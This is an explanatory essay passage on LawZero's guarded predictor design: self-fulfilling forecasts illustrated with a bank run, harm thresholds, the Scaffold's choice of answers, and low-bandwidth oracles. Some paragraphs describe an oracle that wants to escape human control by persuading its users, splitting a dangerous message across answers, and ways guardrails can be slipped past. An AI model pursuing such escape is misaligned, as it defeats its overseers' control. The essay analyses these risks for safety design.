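Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Randomly initialized networks almost never predict well, so directly counting the dangerous ones among the good predictors is not feasible. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the assumption, though a search that found none would not prove it.

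The wider safety case also assumes that the prior and dataset are neutral, and that an exact posterior behind the guardrail would be safe over a whole series of releases. The second assumption has to cover the whole series because many small, acceptable risks could add up. The safety case does not cover misuse, harm from honest mistakes, or interactions between several Predictors. The authors give requirements for a training method and reasons to expect that meeting them would help, but they have not trained a Predictor that meets them.

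### Later runs and the choice between models

A fixed dataset prevents feedback from released answers only during the training run that uses it. Bengio and colleagues allow the dataset for the next training run to include later observations of those answers' effects. For example, if the newspaper's system publishes a 61% chance of a bank run for each of many similar banks, and slightly more than 61% of them suffer one, the next Predictor learns from these outcomes.

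This need not repeat the blind retraining that raised the newspaper's forecast from 0.61 to almost 0.9. If the records include the published forecasts, the next Predictor can learn how depositors react to them and separate that effect from the banks' own weakness. If the records include only the bank runs, the Predictor may treat the earlier system's influence as fragility in the banks. Its forecasts would then build in that influence, although nobody selected either system for causing bank runs.

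Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They also prove that retraining on data distorted by earlier predictions can improve guarantees on how well a model generalizes. Excluding all such data from later training might therefore do more harm than good.

Choosing between models reopens the loop more directly. Suppose a developer has one model that publishes 0.9 for the newspaper's bank and another that publishes 0.973. Training may have rewarded neither for its influence, but after release the second gets the better average score, −0.252 against −0.325. A developer who keeps the model with the better score therefore selects the one that makes bank runs more likely. The developer plays the role that the program plays in the outer loop of the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

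In their design, Bengio and colleagues forbid training a predictor on feedback from its released answers, but this rule does not bind customers. If customers buy whichever forecasting service has the best public record, the market may select for services whose forecasts influence the outcomes they predict, even if every developer follows the rule.

This pressure may be weak. In the experiments, the outer loop needed large populations and frequent selection, and it copied the winners' parameters, so small advantages could accumulate. A company that compares five models once a year and trains each new one from scratch selects far less intensively. Continually testing thousands of variants on users and building on the winners would be much closer to the experiments.

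Developers can still check accuracy on new events without rewarding influence if they have each model make some forecasts that nobody reads and compare the models only on those. This uses Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures to evaluate finished models, which should take far fewer hidden answers than training a model. In the newspaper's case, depositors would not react to the hidden forecasts, so exaggerating the risk of a run would give a model no advantage.

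## Choosing which answers and explanations to release

Even with a perfectly trained Predictor, the newspaper's bank has three correct forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and no evidence about the bank can determine which one to publish. In LawZero's 2026 design, the Scaffold uses ordinary code to make that choice when a user asks the question.

### Finding an answer that stays correct

The Scaffold tests possible answers on the Predictor before it releases one. For a value q, it asks how probable the event y would be, given the evidence x, if the system released q. Bengio and colleagues want the released value to satisfy

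q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ the released answer. In words, the figure has to match the Predictor's estimate of what will happen after its release. This is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p again, except that f is now an estimate inside the system. The newspaper had to publish a wrong forecast to find out that it was wrong, whereas the Scaffold can search without publishing anything. Released figures have a fixed number of binary digits. With ten digits there are only 1,023 values between 0 and 1, so a program could try them all.

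If nobody would react, there is only one solution. There can also be only one when people do react. For example, the solution for the bank that the government may rescue is about 0.52.

When no value satisfies the equation, Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold release one that roughly minimizes the gap between the two sides. This is a poor way to choose a forecast when a small change in it can abruptly change how people react. In the earlier example, the government rescues every bank whose published probability of failure is at least 0.5, and a bank fails with probability 0.2 if rescued and 0.8 if not. If forecasts are limited to whole percentage points, the smallest gap is 0.30, at a forecast of 0.50, which triggers the rescue. If the government raises its threshold to 0.52, the smallest gap is 0.29, at a forecast of 0.51, and the government does not rescue the bank. Both forecasts are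 off by about 30 percentage points, but the bank is four times as likely to fail after the second.

Where several values fit, the Scaffold needs some other reason to prefer one. The main candidate is the harm estimate that the guardrail uses.

### Comparing release with silence

The guardrail subtracts the log-odds of harm if the system returns "noprediction" from the log-odds of harm if it releases q, and withholds q if the difference reaches a threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. In the newspaper's case, suppose the harmful event is a run on the bank, which has a probability of 0.3 if the system releases nothing.

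| Released forecast | Probability of a run | Change in log-odds compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +3.04 |

A threshold of 1 would block 0.6 and 0.9 and let 0.1 through.

For rare events, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The same threshold therefore blocks an answer that raises the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to three in a million, but allows one that raises the risk of a run from 30% to 53%. Designers who also worry about common harms would need a lower threshold for them.

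The chance of harm without release matters as much as the chance after it. In LawZero's toxin example, releasing the figure leads to a 30% chance of harm. If the chance were 1% without the figure, release would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7. If the user were already 25% likely to cause the harm, release would raise the log-odds by only 0.25, and the figure might be allowed.

The July 2026 paper is not quite consistent about which figure the guardrail checks. In its definition of harm, q is at least an approximate solution of the consistency condition, but its definition of the guarded system uses the Predictor's plain estimate. If that estimate were 0.3 for the newspaper's bank, it would pass the guardrail but still be wrong, because releasing it would lower the chance of a run to about 0.25.

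Small increases can add up. Three releases that each add 0.9 to the log-odds would all stay under a threshold of 1, but together they would raise the risk of a run from 30% to 86%. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail access to earlier releases and suggest dividing an overall risk budget among releases, but they leave the details to later work.

They also assume that withholding an answer is cautious, and say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. A bank may well be such a case. If depositors learn that the system publishes reassuring figures and withholds alarming ones, they will take "noprediction" as a warning. If that word alone makes a run 80% likely, releasing 0.9 adds only 0.81 to the log-odds, so the threshold that blocked the figure before no longer does.

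### Choosing the safer forecast

Bengio and colleagues permit the Scaffold to prefer, among consistent answers, the one with the lower predicted probability of harm. In the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, the Scaffold would then release 0.1. The guardrail could not produce this result alone, because it can only block answers. Without this preference, a Scaffold that settled on 0.9 first would return "noprediction" and leave the risk of a run at 0.3, even though a correct and safer forecast was available.

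LawZero has also suggested a different rule. In a footnote to their March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues write that the choice can be made without considering consequences, for example by picking the prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, the Scaffold would pick 0.6. It would have no goal for the bank, but releasing that forecast would double the chance of a run compared with saying nothing. With the guardrail in place, the user would probably get no figure.

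Under the rule that prefers the safer forecast, the Scaffold releases 0.1 because of the effect that releasing it has. If alarming forecasts prevented runs instead of causing them, the Scaffold would release a different figure. This choice would count as a decision under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, with avoiding a run as its goal. The design therefore moves agency from the Predictor into code. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe the guarded system as "intentionally consequence-sensitive" and require its selection criteria to be explicit and audited.

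Moving the goal into code has advantages. An auditor can find the line that ranks candidates by predicted harm, and a log can record the rejected 0.9 beside the released 0.1. The consistency condition also limits how far the Scaffold can steer. Releasing 0.03 would cut the chance of a run to about 8%, slightly lower than with 0.1, but the Scaffold is not allowed to release 0.03 because it would be false.

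An audit of the code does not check the estimates that the code uses. Even if every line of the Scaffold ran as its programmers intended, the Predictor could overestimate the chance of a run by six points after every possible release. No value near 0.1 would then satisfy the condition, and the only value left would be close to 1. The guardrail would block that value, so the user would get no answer and the risk would stay at 0.3.

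Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the system's designers, who can write it in ordinary language. They call the choice of definition a very difficult normative question, and add that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This argument is less convincing when the Scaffold also uses the definition to choose among correct answers, although three candidates leave little room to exploit a flaw.

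The definition can still favour some people over others. If the harmful event is a run, the Scaffold selects reassuring forecasts whether or not the bank is sound. If the bank is insolvent, a forecast of 0.1 may persuade depositors to keep their savings there and lose them. A depositor might define the harm as that loss, while a supervisor might define it as the run. A vaguer definition, such as "serious financial harm to customers", would cover both. But under the 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues, an output counts as risky if it breaks any plausible reading of the rules, so the guardrail might block both 0.1 and 0.9.

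### Questions with impossible premises

The 2025 paper names a second way in which several answers can be equally correct, and this one doesn't depend on anybody's reaction. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

Suppose a user asks how likely a bank is to fail, given that it closed for good in March and traded normally in April. The premise is impossible, so both parts of the ratio that defines the conditional probability are zero, and any answer from 0 to 1 satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the rule in logic that a contradiction implies everything. They worry that a hidden process in the network could use this freedom to pick answers for the effects they would have, and that training would never penalize it.

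Premises that are merely very improbable cause a milder version of the problem. If x has a probability of one in a million, and x and y together have a probability of two in ten million, the probability of y given x is 20%. An error that adds three in ten million to the second figure changes the result to 50%.

Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject impossible premises. It could also reject premises below some small probability, especially where harm could follow. Applied literally, this second rule would block legitimate questions. A bank supervisor may want to know what happens if the three largest banks fail on the same day, which is improbable but is the kind of event stress tests are meant to examine. Ordinary evidence can also be improbable simply because it is detailed. A file of 40 independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely as not, has a probability of about one in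 a trillion. A usable rule would have to distinguish detailed files from far-fetched ones.

Questions about what would happen if nobody read the answer can have the same flaw. According to the 2025 paper, any probability may again look valid if such a scenario contradicts the system's data.

The Scaffold's search would run into this problem without the do(...) form. A Scaffold that always picks the safest forecast never releases 0.9. If the Predictor has learned this, the question "how likely is a run, given that the system released 0.9?" has an impossible premise, and the Predictor could return anything. A high estimate would confirm the Scaffold's choice not to release 0.9, so no later outcome could contradict the estimate. The do(...) form avoids this by setting the figure from outside, because a causal model gives the effects of an intervention even if nobody ever carries it out. The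 answer is well defined but may still be wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

### When the explanation goes out with the number

The consistency condition and the guardrail both deal with a number, but Bengio and colleagues also allow the system to return the Explainer's statements. In 2025, they wanted users to be able to question any part of a justification and get a more detailed one. A depositor might then read "the bank is hiding losses on property loans".

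LawZero treats the Explainer as untrusted because the Predictor assigns a probability to each of its statements, but a reader may weigh those statements differently. Some depositors will remember "hiding losses" and forget the 10% printed next to it. Others may believe the 10% and withdraw their money anyway, since they lose little by moving their savings to another bank.

Say the Scaffold releases 0.1 together with that sentence, and the sentence frightens enough people to make the probability of a run 0.5. A check on the number alone predicts that the log-odds of a run will fall by 1.35. In fact they rise by 0.85. The number is also wrong now, because 0.1 was correct only if it went out by itself. Once text goes with the answer, the consistency condition needs the text as well. With e for the explanation, it becomes

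q = Q(y | x, do(release q and e)),

and a different explanation may require a different number.

The formal analysis in the July 2026 paper does not include e. Its released answer is either a number or "noprediction", and its guardrail formula compares those two. The paper's general definition of a guardrail is broader and covers the risks of any candidate output. In one of its examples, a guardrail checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. The design could therefore include a check on explanations, but the safety theorem is about released numbers and would have to be extended to cover a system that also releases text.

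Checking whether the statements are true would not be enough either. "The bank hid losses last year" may be true and still start a bank run. The harm estimate has to be based on the exact wording, because one accurate explanation of a figure can frighten people much more than another.

A system also has far more freedom in choosing words than in choosing a number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true may choose a phrasing that makes its answer self-fulfilling. A ten-digit binary number has 1,024 possible values, while a 100-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10³⁰⁰. LawZero's Explainer is not supposed to receive that kind of reward, but the Scaffold could accidentally introduce some of the same pressure. Suppose every available explanation of a forecast is harmful, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance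 of wrongly passing each one. The chance of releasing a harmful explanation is 1% if the Scaffold requests only one, but 63% if it keeps requesting them until one passes, up to 100 times. The rule that the Scaffold's selections must be explicit and audited would apply to this loop, and an auditor should want a limit on the number of attempts.

### Restricting the list of possible answers

Besides their counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no.

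In the worst case, an oracle is as intelligent as anyone cares to imagine, it wants to escape human control, and some message exists that would persuade its users to release it. If people can estimate the length of the shortest such message, they can restrict the oracle to shorter answers. The oracle's reward must also depend on only one answer at a time, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message across a series of individually harmless answers.

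The same danger arises with more than one oracle. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half comes from a safe list of 32, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

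Limiting a low-bandwidth oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling ones, because people read every answer and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. If the oracle is asked whether the newspaper's bank will suffer a run, it could answer either "yes" or "no" and be right nine times in ten, so even a one-bit answer can cause a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. The bank question fails that test because "no" would be the better guess without an answer, at 70%, but "yes" is just as accurate once people read it.

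In LawZero's terms, the low-bandwidth oracle keeps its goal but loses most of its affordances. LawZero would let the Predictor return finer probabilities, and perhaps explanations, to many users because the Predictor is meant to have no goal. If it did have one, the amount of information released would matter, since a hundred ten-bit answers carry 1,000 bits, far more than the five in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. But the Predictor has no memory between queries, which would make it harder to coordinate a message across answers.

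### What each kind of release costs

| What the system releases | What the harm check has to cover | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How people interpret the silence | The forecast, even if it would have helped |
| One answer from a short list | Every answer on the list, and combinations of answers | Exact probabilities, and any answer nobody thought to list |
| A number | The effect of that number | The reasons behind it |
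| A number and an explanation | The joint effect of the number and the wording | Speed, and any explanation that the check blocks |

Withholding answers can deprive users of a great deal of useful information. Fornasiere and colleagues think a safe public version might need only two restrictions, one of which bars questions about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. But a bank run consists of what depositors do, so a strict reading would also exclude the newspaper's question about one, along with most questions about economics and politics.

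Short lists of possible answers are more useful than they look. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a funder who asks an oracle which of several research projects will do best. The funder supports the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one. The oracle only has to name one item from a list, and the funder can judge success without defining it in advance, but the funder must also support a second project that nobody recommended.

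A number alone is easier to check than a number with text, but the text lets a knowledgeable reader catch mistakes that the number doesn't show. In the supervisor's case, the Explainer's failure to propose a takeover raised the estimate from 0.59 to 0.71, and the supervisor would close the bank. A supervisor who knows that a larger bank has agreed to buy this one can notice the omission and ask again, but only if they receive the two hypotheses behind the estimate along with the number.

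The Scaffold could therefore send the explanation to the supervisor and give the public only a number or nothing. The harm check would then have to estimate what the supervisor will do with the explanation, including the chance that it leaks.
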